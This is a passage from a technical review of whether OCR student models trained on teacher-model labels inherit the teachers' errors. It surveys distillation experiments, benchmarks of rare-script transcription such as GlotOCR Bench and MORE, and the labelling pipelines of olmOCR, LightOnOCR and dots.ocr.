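Distillation did not always reduce accuracy when examples were scarce. When the researchers thinned out CIFAR-10, a similar ten-class dataset, distillation raised accuracy on the hardest class from 60.3% to 64.7%. They suggest that a model can learn some classes from only a few examples. If the same is true of scripts, distillation might reduce accuracy less on a rare letter with a distinctive shape than on one that looks like a common letter.

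Their remedy gives the teacher a separate weight for each class:

α = max(0, average of [p(correct class) − mean p(other classes)])

Here *p* is the teacher's probability, averaged over labelled images of that class that the teacher has not trained on. The student gives weight α to the teacher and 1 − α to the correct label. If the teacher gives the correct class 70% on average and each of 99 others about 0.3%, α is about 0.7. If it gives the correct class less than the others typically get, α is zero and the student ignores the teacher for that class. On the thinned CIFAR-100, the method raised accuracy to 4.2% on the ten hardest classes and 48.6% overall. On a thinned version of ImageNet, accuracy on the 100 hardest classes stayed at 1.1%, compared with 1.4% for the control. The method also needs correct labels for the rare classes, to set the weights and to replace the teacher.

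An overall score can also mislead when a model relies on shortcuts, clues that usually accompany the right answer in training but do not determine it. For example, a model may identify a water bird by the water in the background of the photograph. Debiasing methods train models to rely less on such clues. Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025), in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, tested whether distillation passes this benefit from teacher to student, using two image datasets and two text datasets. They measured reliance on shortcuts as the gap between a model's accuracy on ordinary test examples and its accuracy on examples where the shortcut fails.

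This gap differed by an average of 12.7 percentage points between teachers and their students, but by only 2.2 points between those students and control students that Cheng and colleagues trained with the same debiasing methods and no teacher. Most of the loss of debiasing therefore seems to come from using a smaller model. The distilled students did slightly better than the controls on ordinary examples and about the same where the shortcut failed, so even the 2.2 points mostly reflect an improvement on the easier examples and are fairly weak evidence that distillation does harm.

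A larger teacher did not reliably help, and sometimes made the student rely more on shortcuts. Of the three remedies tested, better training data worked best, reducing the difference from the controls to 0.5 points. Passing the skill down through progressively smaller models reduced the difference to 1.6 points, and starting the student from the teacher's weights reduced it to 2.0.

Researchers can also vary the amount of machine-written data. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter language model from Meta, on mixtures of real text and text written by the same model. The machine-written share was 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50%, with the 0% model as the control. This is closer to self-training than to distillation from a stronger teacher, but it tests whether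 a model trained on generated text picks up tendencies in that text.

In one experiment, Llama wrote biographies for six professions, following prompts that introduced gender bias in different ways or did not mention gender. Models fine-tuned on data that included these biographies were then tested on identifying a person's profession from a biography. At every share of machine-written data and with every kind of prompt, accuracy rose for men and fell for women. With the neutral prompt, Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men in most of the professions, so counting them would not have revealed the problem. When the researchers repeated the process over several rounds, each time with half the data machine-written, accuracy eventually fell for men too.

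In Li and colleagues' experiments on cultural bias, generated text made models worse at detecting misogyny and homophobia, but making it 10% or 20% of the training data generally improved performance on tasks less closely tied to the bias. The gender effect reversed with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. When Li and colleagues replaced half of 89,600 real biographies with biased machine-written ones, the fine-tuned model recommended lower salaries for men and higher ones for women than before. They suspect that OpenAI's training for fairness had made the model sensitive to gender bias. A team therefore can't predict the direction of a student's change just from knowing that its training text is biased.

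Ordinary machine-written text may reduce social bias. In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on stories or computer code from an unmodified teacher. They asked it questions about social groups without giving enough information to answer, so "unknown" was the only correct reply. The bias score, which rises when a model picks the stereotyped group instead, fell by 3.4 to 7.9 points from its level before fine-tuning, across both kinds of text and both training lengths tested. The study had no control trained on human-written stories and code, so the drop could be an effect of fine-tuning in general.

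### Tendencies that spread through other data

In the experiments so far, the student trained on teacher outputs for the same kind of task on which it later failed. A student can also pick up a tendency through different tasks. *LINGUDISTILL* (Irawan, Fuadi and colleagues, 2026) reports a case of this in a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and writes text. Developers often build such a model by adding image input to a finished language model, and the extra training can weaken its language skills. To restore them, the researchers used the original text-only model as the teacher. Because it could not process an image directly, they gave it access to the student's internal representation of the image.

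The student trained on 17 datasets. For the eight that mostly required reasoning or knowledge, it learned from a mixture of the teacher's probabilities and the correct answers. For the nine that involved documents or text in images, it learned from the correct answers alone. The control trained on the same data for the same 4,000 steps, without the teacher.

The teacher restored some of the lost ability. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, the student scored 67.6% and the control 59.2%. But on OCRBench, a 1,000-item test of reading text in images, the student scored 600 and the control 726. The student failed on 11 of 50 items with letter strings that are not words, while the control failed on 4. In one case the student wrongly corrected "PEAEC" to "peace".

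Irawan and colleagues attribute this to a stronger language prior. The student could still recognise letters, scoring 133 out of 150 on printed text against the control's 137. The biggest gap was in picking out information from documents such as receipts, where the student scored 84 out of 200 and the control 147. It would give a shop's opening hours when asked for the date, or a subtotal when asked for the total. It also paraphrased where it should have copied, for example by writing 5.04 as 5.

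The student misread 20 of 50 handwritten words, but the control misread 11 of those 20, which leaves nine errors that might come from the teacher. The student also correctly read three words that the control misread. The control is needed to interpret the total score as well. The starting model scored 760 on OCRBench before any of this training, and comparing the student with it would suggest that distillation lowered the score by 160 points. However, further training without the teacher accounts for 34 of those points.

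The document datasets contained none of the teacher's outputs, so checking their labels would have found no teacher errors. The student must have acquired the stronger prior from the other eight datasets. When the researchers used the teacher on all 17 datasets, in a run with slightly different settings, the OCRBench score fell further, to 452. Not using the teacher on the reading tasks therefore seems to have limited the damage but not prevented it.

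These results come from one small model family, with a single training run for each version. With only 50 non-words, chance could account for part of the gap between 11 failures and 4. The same mechanism could plausibly affect low-resource languages, though Irawan and colleagues did not test this. A teacher trained mostly on English may assign a correctly spelled Yorùbá word about as low a probability as "PEAEC", and a student with the same prior might replace the word with a more probable one.

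Subliminal learning is a more extreme case, in which the training data appears unrelated to the trait that spreads. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025). A teacher instructed to love cats continued lists of random numbers, and a filter discarded any output that contained anything besides numbers and separators, so the remaining lists never mentioned cats. A student fine-tuned on those lists never saw the instruction, but it became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

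Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. It appeared when they used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The effect was strongest with a moderate number of additional weights and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions given before a user's question. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the system prompt was the same as in training, but in 12.9% when there was no system prompt. The untrained model did so in 8.9%.

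Many low-resource projects probably use LoRA because it needs little compute, and they often use the same prompt in training and deployment, so they might meet the conditions for the effect. But these experiments transferred preferences, such as a favourite animal, and do not show that a habit of misreading a letter would pass from teacher to student through unrelated text.

### The missing low-resource experiment

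In these experiments, the harm often affected only uncommon cases, and a student could do worse than its control on those cases while scoring better overall. The harm also depended on the team's choices, such as how the teacher searches for its outputs, how much weight it gets for each class and which tasks it labels. These results are a reason to compare how often the student and a control make specific errors before deciding whether a teacher is good enough.

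None of these experiments involved a low-resource language. The thinned image collections imitate a shortage of examples, but a rare image class is a poor substitute for a whole script that the teacher has barely seen. The Hindi speech experiment by Kumar and colleagues comes closer. They found that Whisper's transcripts produced a better student than human transcripts did. But they compared character error rates, which combine all errors, so it is unclear whether the student made fewer mistakes of every kind or replaced common small ones with rarer and more serious ones, as the translation students did.

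To test whether a student inherits its teacher's errors, a team could take a few thousand Khmer pages that people have already transcribed and have a teacher model transcribe the same pages. It would then fine-tune one copy of a model on the human transcriptions and another copy on the teacher's. For each copy, it would count invented words, characters from the wrong script and misplaced lines separately. The team would need to train each copy several times, because the rarest failures vary a lot between runs.

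The outcome is hard to predict. A teacher that knows little Khmer would probably make more consistent errors than the translation teachers did, which would hurt the student's performance. But the student could still outperform its control, as happened in Hindi.

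## Benchmarks of teachers: why errors concentrate in under-represented languages and scripts

No one has run that experiment yet, so most of the evidence on low-resource scripts comes from benchmarks of models that could serve as teachers. These benchmarks can measure how often a teacher misreads a script and whether it makes the same kind of mistake each time, both of which largely determine what a student copies. They cannot measure inheritance itself because they include no students or control students.

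### Accuracy in 158 scripts

*GlotOCR Bench* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 158 of the 172 scripts in Unicode. Twelve of the models were open-weight, and the other two were commercial models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

The researchers collected real sentences, preferably of 30 to 100 characters, and rendered them as images. They used up to 100 sentences for most scripts, 4,000 for Latin, and 400 each for Arabic, Cyrillic, Devanagari and Chinese characters. For each sentence, their program picked a random font from Google's free collection, after discarding any that could not display every character. Latin had 1,907 font families, while at least half of the rarest scripts had only one. The program then made one image with the text on plain white and another that imitated an old document, with paper texture, faded ink, warping and blur.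 The team checked ten images per script by eye.

The table groups scripts into three tiers by how common they are on the web. For each tier, it gives the percentage of near-perfect transcriptions (those with a character error rate of 5% or less), averaged over the scripts in that tier.

| Tier | Scripts | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-4.1 | Average of 14 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Latin | 95.3 | 83.2 | 87.6 |
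| Mid | Arabic, Chinese, Cyrillic, Devanagari, Greek, Hebrew, Japanese, Korean, Thai | 82.7 | 66.7 | 60.0 |
| Low | The other 148 | 7.7 | 1.6 | 2.3 |

Gemini averaged 7.7% in the low tier, tying for the best score with two open-weight models, dots.ocr and dots.mocr. It transcribed 99% of the Tamil sentences and 98% of the Gujarati ones near-perfectly, but only 28% of the Khmer ones, and it had no success in 130 of the 148 scripts.

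The low tier groups Tamil and Bengali with Linear B and Egyptian hieroglyphs, so its average is a poor guide to any particular living language. Still, for 103 scripts, none of the 14 models ever answered in the right script. These include scripts that people use today, such as N'Ko and Adlam in West Africa and Ol Chiki in India.

Kargaran and colleagues scored each output in four forms (as written, reversed, in lower case and without combining marks) and kept the best score. A model can therefore write Arabic backwards or leave out accents without losing points. The benchmark also shows vertical scripts such as Mongolian horizontally, and its short texts have no columns, so it barely tests reading order.

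These results date from April 2026, and Flash-Lite is a small, cheap model. *MDPBench* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested the larger Gemini 3 Pro on pages in 17 languages. It scored 88.4 out of 100 on languages in Latin script and 84.1 on the others, a gap of 4.3 points, compared with an average of 14 across all the models. That suggests stronger models have closed much of the gap for widely used scripts. However, every non-Latin script in MDPBench belongs to GlotOCR Bench's middle tier, so the result doesn't show how well models read the other 148 scripts. *OCR in the Foundation Model Era* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey from November, still lists multilingual coverage among the gaps in OCR evaluation.

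### Text in the wrong script

Kargaran and colleagues also used a program to identify the main script of each output. Averaged over all scripts and models, 12.5% of the outputs were in the right script, 68.4% were cross-script hallucinations, 13.1% were debris such as repeated digits or punctuation, and 6.0% were empty. These averages weight every script equally, so they mostly reflect results on rare scripts.

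For a team collecting pseudo-labels, empty outputs are much better than outputs in the wrong script. The team can discard a blank label automatically, but a fluent line of Arabic in place of Syriac goes into the training set unless someone checks the script. Models differ a lot in how often they make each error. The output of dots.ocr was empty 42.1% of the time and in the wrong script 38.3% of the time, which would make it a safer teacher than its accuracy alone suggests.

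When teacher models write in the wrong script, they mostly use Latin, Arabic or Devanagari. They replace many rare scripts with a better-known relative: Syriac with Arabic, Coptic with Greek, Newa (a script of Nepal) with Devanagari, and Tangut with Chinese characters. By the definition used here, that is a systematic error, at least in the choice of script. The benchmark does not report whether a given Syriac letter always becomes the same Arabic letter. If the letters vary, a student might learn to write Arabic in place of Syriac without learning any fixed spelling.

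An output can also be in the right script and still be inaccurate. GPT-4.1 transcribed every Khmer sentence in Khmer letters and every Ethiopic sentence in Ethiopic letters, but none of those transcriptions was near-perfect. In Sinhala, 1% of transcriptions were near-perfect. Checking only the script of each pseudo-label would not catch these errors.

One experiment tested whether the models simply needed to know which script they were looking at. The prompt given to GPT-4.1 named the language and script and listed all the distinct characters in the image in Unicode order. Of the 149 scripts with long enough texts, 125 showed no change, 21 improved and 3 got worse. The average gain was 0.7 percentage points.

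GPT-4.1 seems unable to tell apart the letters of most rare scripts. If it could recognise them and was only defaulting to the wrong script, this hint should have helped far more. The near-perfect threshold may hide some progress, since a transcription that improves from 90% wrong to 40% wrong still counts as a failure. Nobody ran the test on the other 13 models.

The hint did help with some scripts the model already knew. Accuracy on Chinese characters rose by more than 20 points, because GPT-4.1 had been writing common characters in place of rare ones that look similar. Accuracy on Cyrillic and Thai also improved noticeably.

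### Reading order

Reading-order errors show up only on real page layouts. Li and colleagues built MDPBench from 850 digital pages, including newspapers, textbooks and handwritten notes, and photographed each page three times after printing it or showing it on a screen. They found that models such as PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 and dots.ocr often read the left column first on two-column Arabic pages. Arabic readers start on the right, so the models output the second half of the text before the first. Li and colleagues give examples of this error but not its rate.

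*MORE* (2026), a benchmark from the Chinese company Tencent, does report rates. It covers 149 languages, using one page from each of up to ten web documents per language. It scores text and reading order separately, on a scale where 100 means identical to the correct answer. Text is scored on blocks that people had already located on the page, so taking blocks in the wrong order does not lower the text score. The results below are for 11 languages in Arabic script.

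| Model | Text | Reading order |
|---|---|---|
| PaddleOCR-VL | 80.5 | 76.8 |
| HunyuanOCR | 80.2 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 78.9 | 88.5 |
| dots.ocr | 76.2 | 94.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 75.9 | 80.7 |
| DeepSeek-OCR | 59.1 | 99.6 |
| MinerU2.5 | 9.4 | 39.1 |

PaddleOCR-VL has the best text score but the second-worst reading order. DeepSeek-OCR has almost perfect reading order but misreads much of the text. A team that picked its Arabic teacher by text accuracy alone could therefore choose one that scrambles columns. These figures come from at most about 110 pages, so small differences between models mean little.

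Vertical writing causes similar trouble. *CHURRO* (Semnani, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined 155 collections of historical documents, totalling 99,491 pages from the 3rd century BC to the 20th century. Most of these pages and their human transcriptions were used to train Qwen 2.5 VL, an open-weight model with 3 billion parameters. In a sample of 50 outputs, the share with major reading-order errors was 42% for the original model and 16% after training. Wrongly ordered columns were the most common problem. Errors were more frequent in East Asian scripts, where the original model often failed to recognise that the text ran from top to bottom.

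Training on human transcriptions also reduced the share of outputs with major hallucinations from 36% to zero in the same sample. Given an 18th-century Dutch letter it could not read, the untrained model wrote "Dit is een brief" ("This is a letter").

### Languages that share a script

A model that reads a script well in one language may read it badly in another. Across 80 languages in Latin script, MORE found little sign of this in plain text, where five of its seven models averaged between 94.7 and 97.8. Scores on tables varied more. One model, dots.ocr, scored 94.9 on tables in Aragonese and 94.0 in Bosnian, but 0 in Welsh, Irish, Breton and Waray, a language of the Philippines. But the whole benchmark contains only 94 tables, so a single page could determine a language's score.

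*MORE* also ran a language-identification program on each model's output. It identified the correct language for 84.4% of dots.ocr's outputs, although their average text accuracy score was 94.5. Misread letters could make one language look like a better-known neighbour, but these programs also confuse closely related languages even when every letter is right. The result is therefore weak evidence that the model was drifting between languages.

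GlotOCR Bench has more sentences per script and shows larger differences. In Latin script, most models transcribed over 90% of sentences near-perfectly in a typical language, but scores for some languages were far lower. The spread was widest in Arabic script, where many languages add letters or use marks that others leave out. All 14 models answered in Arabic letters for at least about 90% of the Arabic-script sentences, and the better ones almost always did, but even the best model transcribed only 63% of the sentences near-perfectly. A teacher's results in Arabic itself could therefore mislead a team working on another language in the same script.

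### Evidence for the possible causes

Lack of training data is the best-supported explanation. Accuracy follows the web-based tiers, but scripts also differ in other ways, so comparing models on the same images is more informative. PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 transcribed 98% of the Tamil sentences and 81% of the Tibetan ones near-perfectly, but never produced output in Georgian. dots.ocr transcribed 97% of the Georgian sentences near-perfectly, and 69% of those in Thaana, the script of the Maldives, where Gemini transcribed none near-perfectly. If one small model transcribes a script well, the script is not too hard for such models, so differences in training data most likely explain the gaps.

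CHURRO provides more direct evidence because Semnani and colleagues compared the same model before and after further training. Accuracy was 100% minus the number of character edits between the model's output and the correct transcription, as a percentage of the longer text's length. After training, accuracy on handwriting rose from 4.8% to 67.4% in Greek, from 5.0% to 59.6% in Japanese and from 2.2% to 25.7% in Khmer.

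These results do not separate two effects of scarce data. A model that has seen few images of a script may not recognise its letters, and a model that has read little text in the script has a language prior that favours other text. The hint experiment gives direct evidence of the prior in a script the model knows. GPT-4.1 chose a common Chinese character in place of a rare one, but it chose the right one when given a list, so it could evidently see enough to do so. In scripts the model barely knows, the hint did not help, which suggests that recognition is the larger problem there. Isolating the prior requires altering the text itself, for example by misspelling words, and checking whether the model copies the change.

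A strong prior would lead a model to turn Syriac into Arabic, but the two scripts also look alike, so confusion between similar characters could explain the error equally well. Researchers have directly observed many confusions of this kind. In Russian documents, Li and colleagues saw models replace Cyrillic letters such as а, Н and О with Latin letters of the same shape. These pairs look identical in most fonts, so only the surrounding text shows which letter is correct. Kargaran and colleagues report that models confuse the Icelandic letter þ with p, and Semnani and colleagues saw "o" in place of "ø".

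Visual similarity between scripts cannot explain every error. Models often answered in Thai when shown Hebrew, and nearly always in Latin letters when shown Ogham, an early Irish script made of strokes along a line. Nobody has varied visual similarity while keeping the training data the same, so the size of its effect is unknown.

The argument that tokenizers contribute to these errors is mostly theoretical. A tokenizer is the program that splits text into the tokens a model reads and writes, and developers usually build it from text in common languages. A letter missing from its vocabulary may have to be written as several tokens, often one for each byte used to store it. A Khmer letter takes three bytes in the standard encoding. If a model gets each token right 98% of the time, independently of the others, it would write a 30-letter sentence without a mistake 55% of the time with one token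 per letter, but only 16% of the time with three.

GlotOCR Bench does not test this explanation. CHURRO provides weak evidence that splitting is not an absolute barrier, because accuracy in Khmer rose after fine-tuning, and ordinary fine-tuning leaves the tokenizer unchanged. Accuracy remained low, however, and tokenization could be one of the reasons. Testing this properly would require training two models on the same pages with different tokenizers.

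There is good evidence that unfamiliar layouts cause reading-order errors. CHURRO contains handwritten and printed Chinese pages, and many of the printed ones are newspaper spreads with vertical text and irregularly shaped articles. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.6% on the handwriting and 6.6% on the print. A lack of Chinese training text is unlikely to explain the difference, since both sets are in Chinese, but the newspapers may also have smaller or fainter type, which could contribute to it. The trained model, which had seen only six pages of printed Chinese, scored 6.2% on the print.

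Layout does not explain why models misread letters. The images in GlotOCR Bench have almost no layout, yet the models still fail on rare scripts. In MDPBench, one version of MinerU2.5 could find the text on Arabic pages but not read it. It scored 89.2 out of 100 for locating blocks of text but 1.3 overall, and its results for Hindi and Russian were similar.

A shortage of human labels lets mistakes survive more than it creates new ones. Even the benchmarks rely on models to draft their answers. MDPBench used three models (PaddleOCR-VL, dots.ocr and Qwen3-VL) to transcribe each block and kept the version most similar to the other two, on the reasoning that correct answers tend to agree while wrong ones are "more random". That works for scattered errors, but if all three models drop the same vowel sign, the error stays in the draft. People then corrected the drafts, and a second person checked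 each page, but any shared error they missed would count as correct.

The annotators for MORE also started from drafts by several models and discarded ambiguous cases, keeping 8,221 of 10,403 blocks of text. The discarded blocks were probably harder than average, so the benchmark may make models look better than they are. In both MDPBench and MORE, some of the models that drafted the labels were also tested. Tencent's HunyuanOCR had the highest overall score in MORE, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses.

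Errors could escape notice under these practices, but nobody has measured how many do. Measuring this would require speakers of each language to transcribe a sample of the same pages without seeing any drafts.

### Web text and the quality of teachers

Reading benchmarks test only the teacher. In *Polyglot Teachers*, Miranda, Vulić and Korhonen (2026) also trained students, though on written questions and answers rather than page images. They compared ten teachers in Arabic, Czech, German, Indonesian, Japanese and Spanish. Each teacher produced 10,500 question-and-answer pairs per language, a third by answering existing questions, a third by translating English questions and answering them, and a third by writing both questions and answers from a few examples. They then fine-tuned OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter open-weight model, on each set. They repeated this process three times and, including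 further experiments, trained 240 students.

They gave each teacher a score in each language that combines two halves. One half rates the generated text for variety, for fluency and for quality as judged by another model. The other half measures how much the student improved on tests of cultural knowledge, conversation and mathematics:

gain = (student − starting model) / (reference model − starting model)

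The reference is a version of OLMo 3 that its developers fine-tuned to follow instructions. A student that matches it has a gain of 1, and one that learned nothing has a gain of 0. The combined score is standardised so that an average teacher scores 0.

In German and Spanish, the average gain was positive with all ten teachers. In Arabic, it was negative with nine of them, which would normally mean that training on the teacher's text made the student worse. The table compares the combined scores with each language's share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages that developers use for training. The medians are calculated from the published results.

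| Language | Share of web text | Median score of the ten teachers |
|---|---|---|
| German | 6.01% | 1.56 |
| Japanese | 5.20% | 0.32 |
| Spanish | 4.37% | 0.92 |
| Czech | 0.99% | 0.17 |
| Indonesian | 0.95% | 0.20 |
| Arabic | 0.65% | −0.48 |

Miranda and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.886 between web share and score, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They describe it as covering 60 pairs of teacher and language, but their *p*-values match a sample of six, one point per language, and the six medians above give the same correlation. Using each language's mean score instead lowers it to 0.71, which could easily be chance with only six languages. The link is plausible and the OCR results point in the same direction, but these correlations are weak evidence for it.

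The study also provides little evidence about inherited errors. Its main experiments had no control students, so poor results in a language could reflect either a bad teacher or the difficulty of improving OLMo 3 in that language. All six languages are far better resourced than Khmer or Yorùbá.

In this comparison of teachers, neither a model's size nor its own results on multilingual tests significantly predicted its score. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters came ninth out of ten on average, behind a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion. Rankings also varied by language. GPT-4o mini was the best teacher in German but eighth in Arabic. A team that chooses its teacher by reputation, or by results in a well-resourced language, may pick one that does badly in the language it needs.

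## Released document-reading models compared with their teachers

The developers of three open-weight page-reading models, olmOCR, LightOnOCR and dots.ocr, have documented which teachers labelled their training pages, so the students' errors can be compared with those of the teachers or the teachers' close relatives. None of the three teams reports training a control student on human transcriptions of the same pages, so these comparisons can suggest but not prove where an error came from.

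### Three training pipelines

olmOCR comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit. Poznanski and colleagues chose its first teacher in October 2024 by looking at outputs for a small set of difficult pages. GPT-4o mini invented too much text, Claude Sonnet 3.5 cost too much, and Gemini 1.5 often returned an error because its output was too close to its own training data. That left GPT-4o. It labelled about 249,000 pages from web PDFs, roughly 60% of them academic, and about 17,000 pages from scanned public-domain books. Before labelling, the team removed documents that were not in English, along with forms, spam and documents with very little text.

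GPT-4o, the teacher, received each page image together with text and positions stored in the PDF file. With the image alone, it was prone to completing sentences that the page left unfinished. The student, which started from the vision-language model Qwen2-VL-7B, received a similar prompt but an image at half the resolution. On a scan with small print, the target text could contain words that the student could not read, and training on such targets may teach a model to guess.

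In *olmOCR 2*, Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo (2025) had GPT-4.1 label 267,962 pages for the next version and trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on them. They also compared the two teachers, which is rare, by training that starting model once on the old labels and once on the new ones. Overall scores on their English-language benchmark were almost the same, at 78.5 and 78.3 out of 100. But the new labels raised the score on tables by 5.0 points and on multi-column pages by 4.0, and lowered it on mathematics papers by 7.8. Changing the labels can evidently change which mistakes a student makes without much changing their number. Not all of this is due to the teacher, because the team also changed the format of equations and tables. The released model then went through reinforcement learning.

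The French company LightOn trained the first version of LightOnOCR on 17 million pages labelled by Qwen2-VL-72B. For the second version, Taghadouini and colleagues switched to the larger Qwen3-VL-235B and expanded the collection to 43 million pages, with more scans, scientific papers and documents in European languages, especially French. GPT-4o labelled some snippets, such as single paragraphs and headings. For some scientific papers, the team generated both the page image and the correct text from the paper's source files, so it needed no teacher. The team also added public OCR datasets, citing *olmOCR 2*, so GPT-4.1 may be an indirect teacher too.

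LightOnOCR's image encoder came from Mistral Small 3.1 and its text decoder from Qwen3, and the layers connecting them started with random weights. The combined model therefore could not read a page before this training, unlike the models that olmOCR started from.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *dots.ocr*, describe a longer chain, built at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu:

1. Qwen2.5-VL-72B took English documents that already had labels and rewrote them in other languages, keeping the layout. Software then turned the new documents into page images.
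2. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on these documents and had it label millions of real PDFs, with extra weight on rare languages and complicated tables.
3. A new, smaller model trained on the results. Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct searched that model's output for errors, and people corrected the ones it confirmed, which produced over 15,000 training samples.

The 72-billion-parameter teacher cannot misread a letter in this scheme, because the page image is made from its text. If it misspells a Khmer word, the image contains the same misspelling, so the label is still a correct transcription. The 7-billion-parameter model can introduce misreadings in the second step, when it labels real pages.

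The weak point of the third step is that the checker belongs to the same family as the teacher and is the same size as the labeller. If the checker shares a tendency to read ə as "e", it is unlikely to flag the mistake, and no person will see it. Correcting the errors that reached people still helped, because without those corrections the final model's overall error score was 9% higher on English documents and 14% higher on Chinese ones. The researchers did not run this test in other languages, where the models are more likely to make the same mistakes.

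| Model | Who labelled the pages | Starting weights | Training pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| olmOCR-2 | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 267,962, mostly English |
| LightOnOCR-2 | Mainly Qwen3-VL-235B | Qwen3 for text, Mistral Small 3.1 for images | 43 million, mostly in Latin script |
| dots.ocr | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, after training on documents by Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Qwen2.5-1.5B for text, none for images | Millions of PDFs, plus synthetic documents in over 100 languages |

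### Teacher habits in the labels

The teacher that labelled pages for LightOnOCR sometimes added the coordinates of pictures without being instructed to. Taghadouini and colleagues inspected a sample and found the coordinates highly accurate. They removed the coordinates from the main training targets, since a student trained on them would probably have learned to insert numbers that are not on the page. They kept the coordinates in a separate dataset and used it to train a version of the model that locates pictures.

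The teachers' less useful habits included putting watermark text, stray formatting marks and messages such as "this page is empty" in the labels. Different teachers also marked pictures in different ways. The team wrote rules that deleted or standardised all of these. Such habits are fairly easy to catch because they look alike on every page and do not resemble ordinary text. Cleaning up the format does not correct misread letters, because they do resemble ordinary text.

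GPT-4o also tended to describe photographs and diagrams on pages that had no text. Poznanski and colleagues kept these descriptions out of the labels by having GPT-4o fill in a form that let it return no text. The form also asked for the page's language and orientation first, which they believe improved the transcriptions.

### Blank pages

Blank pages are a simple test for hallucination, since any text in the output must be invented. The first olmOCR models failed this test because the program that fed them training pages had a bug that made it skip every blank one, so they were never trained on blank pages. Their teacher, GPT-4o, had seemed a likely source of the error because it tended to invent text when an image was unclear.

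Poznanski and colleagues fixed the program, retrained the model, and released the corrected version in August 2025, about six months after the first release. The model's overall benchmark score was 78.5 both before and after the fix, so the benchmark would not have revealed the problem. The error was not inherited as defined here, because a control student trained on human transcriptions through the same program would also have had no blank pages in its training data.

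LightOnOCR's developers also had a problem with their teacher, which wrote messages such as "this page is empty" for blank pages. A student that learned to copy these messages would add words that weren't on the page. The developers replaced every such message with an empty target. They also kept blank pages in a separate pool to control how often the student saw one, and distorted those images more heavily than the rest. Li and colleagues describe no special treatment of blank pages for dots.ocr, but their checker looked for invented text by examining the page with parts masked or cropped.

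Endless repetition, another fault that looks as if it could be inherited, seems to come at least partly from the way a student generates text. It was the most common failure in the first olmOCR, and it also occurs in LightOnOCR and dots.ocr, which had different teachers. Poznanski and colleagues reduced it by having olmOCR write its answers in YAML instead of JSON, another format for structured data. They suspect that JSON was harder because the model had to keep track of open quotation marks. The translation students described earlier also repeated text endlessly more often than their teachers did.

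### Accuracy of students and teachers

Poznanski and colleagues measured how closely olmOCR imitated its teacher, GPT-4o, by aligning the two models' outputs word by word. On average, 87.5% of the words matched. When GPT-4o transcribed the same pages again, 95.4% matched its earlier output, while GPT-4o mini's output matched 83.3%. olmOCR's output was thus closer to GPT-4o's than that of OpenAI's own smaller model. Still, the match was below 70% for 13% of the documents, compared with 3% when GPT-4o transcribed them again. These figures don't measure accuracy, because copied mistakes also count as matches.

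OmniDocBench, a benchmark of mainly English and Chinese documents, does have correct answers. The scores below are edit distances between each model's output and those answers, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). They come from tables by Li and colleagues and by Taghadouini and colleagues. Each student is listed under its teacher. For dots.ocr, the teacher shown is the 72-billion-parameter model at the top of the chain.

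| Model | English text | Chinese text | English reading order | Chinese reading order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.144 | 0.409 | 0.128 | 0.251 |
| olmOCR, first version | 0.097 | 0.293 | 0.145 | 0.277 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 0.096 | 0.218 | 0.119 | 0.193 |
| LightOnOCR, first version | 0.090 | 0.380 | 0.098 | 0.259 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.092 | 0.180 | 0.106 | 0.168 |
| dots.ocr | 0.032 | 0.066 | 0.040 | 0.067 |

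All three students read English text better than their teachers. olmOCR also made fewer errors than its teacher, GPT-4o, in Chinese. Its training pages were mostly English, so its ability to read Chinese probably comes from its starting model. LightOnOCR did much worse in Chinese than its teacher, Qwen2-VL-72B, so copied mistakes are unlikely to explain most of the gap. More plausible causes are a lack of Chinese training pages and the student's smaller size, at 1 billion parameters against 72 billion.

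olmOCR had slightly higher reading-order error than GPT-4o in both languages, while dots.ocr had less than half the error of Qwen2.5-VL-72B. These averages don't show whether a student's remaining mistakes are the same as its teacher's. Checking this would require comparing their outputs page by page.

A student's score also depends on how it is run, so a score close to its teacher's does not necessarily mean that the teacher is holding it back. On the olmOCR developers' benchmark, GPT-4o scored 68.9 and its student, the first olmOCR, scored 68.2. Poznanski and colleagues then lowered the student's sampling temperature, raising it again only when the model got stuck in a loop, and corrected a mismatch between the prompts used in training and in operation. The score rose to 75.8 with the same teacher labels.

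### Text in the wrong script

GlotOCR Bench tests one of these teachers, GPT-4.1, and its student olmOCR-2. It does not test LightOnOCR-2's teacher, but it does test Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller model from the same family. The percentages below, averaged over scripts, show how Kargaran and colleagues classified each model's outputs.

| Model | Right script | Wrong script | Empty | Debris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
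| GPT-4.1 | 17.6 | 72.1 | 0.9 | 9.4 |
| olmOCR-2 | 14.4 | 81.7 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 11.8 | 70.1 | 3.6 | 14.5 |
| LightOnOCR-2 | 8.3 | 79.2 | 0.9 | 11.6 |
| dots.ocr | 15.8 | 38.3 | 42.1 | 3.8 |

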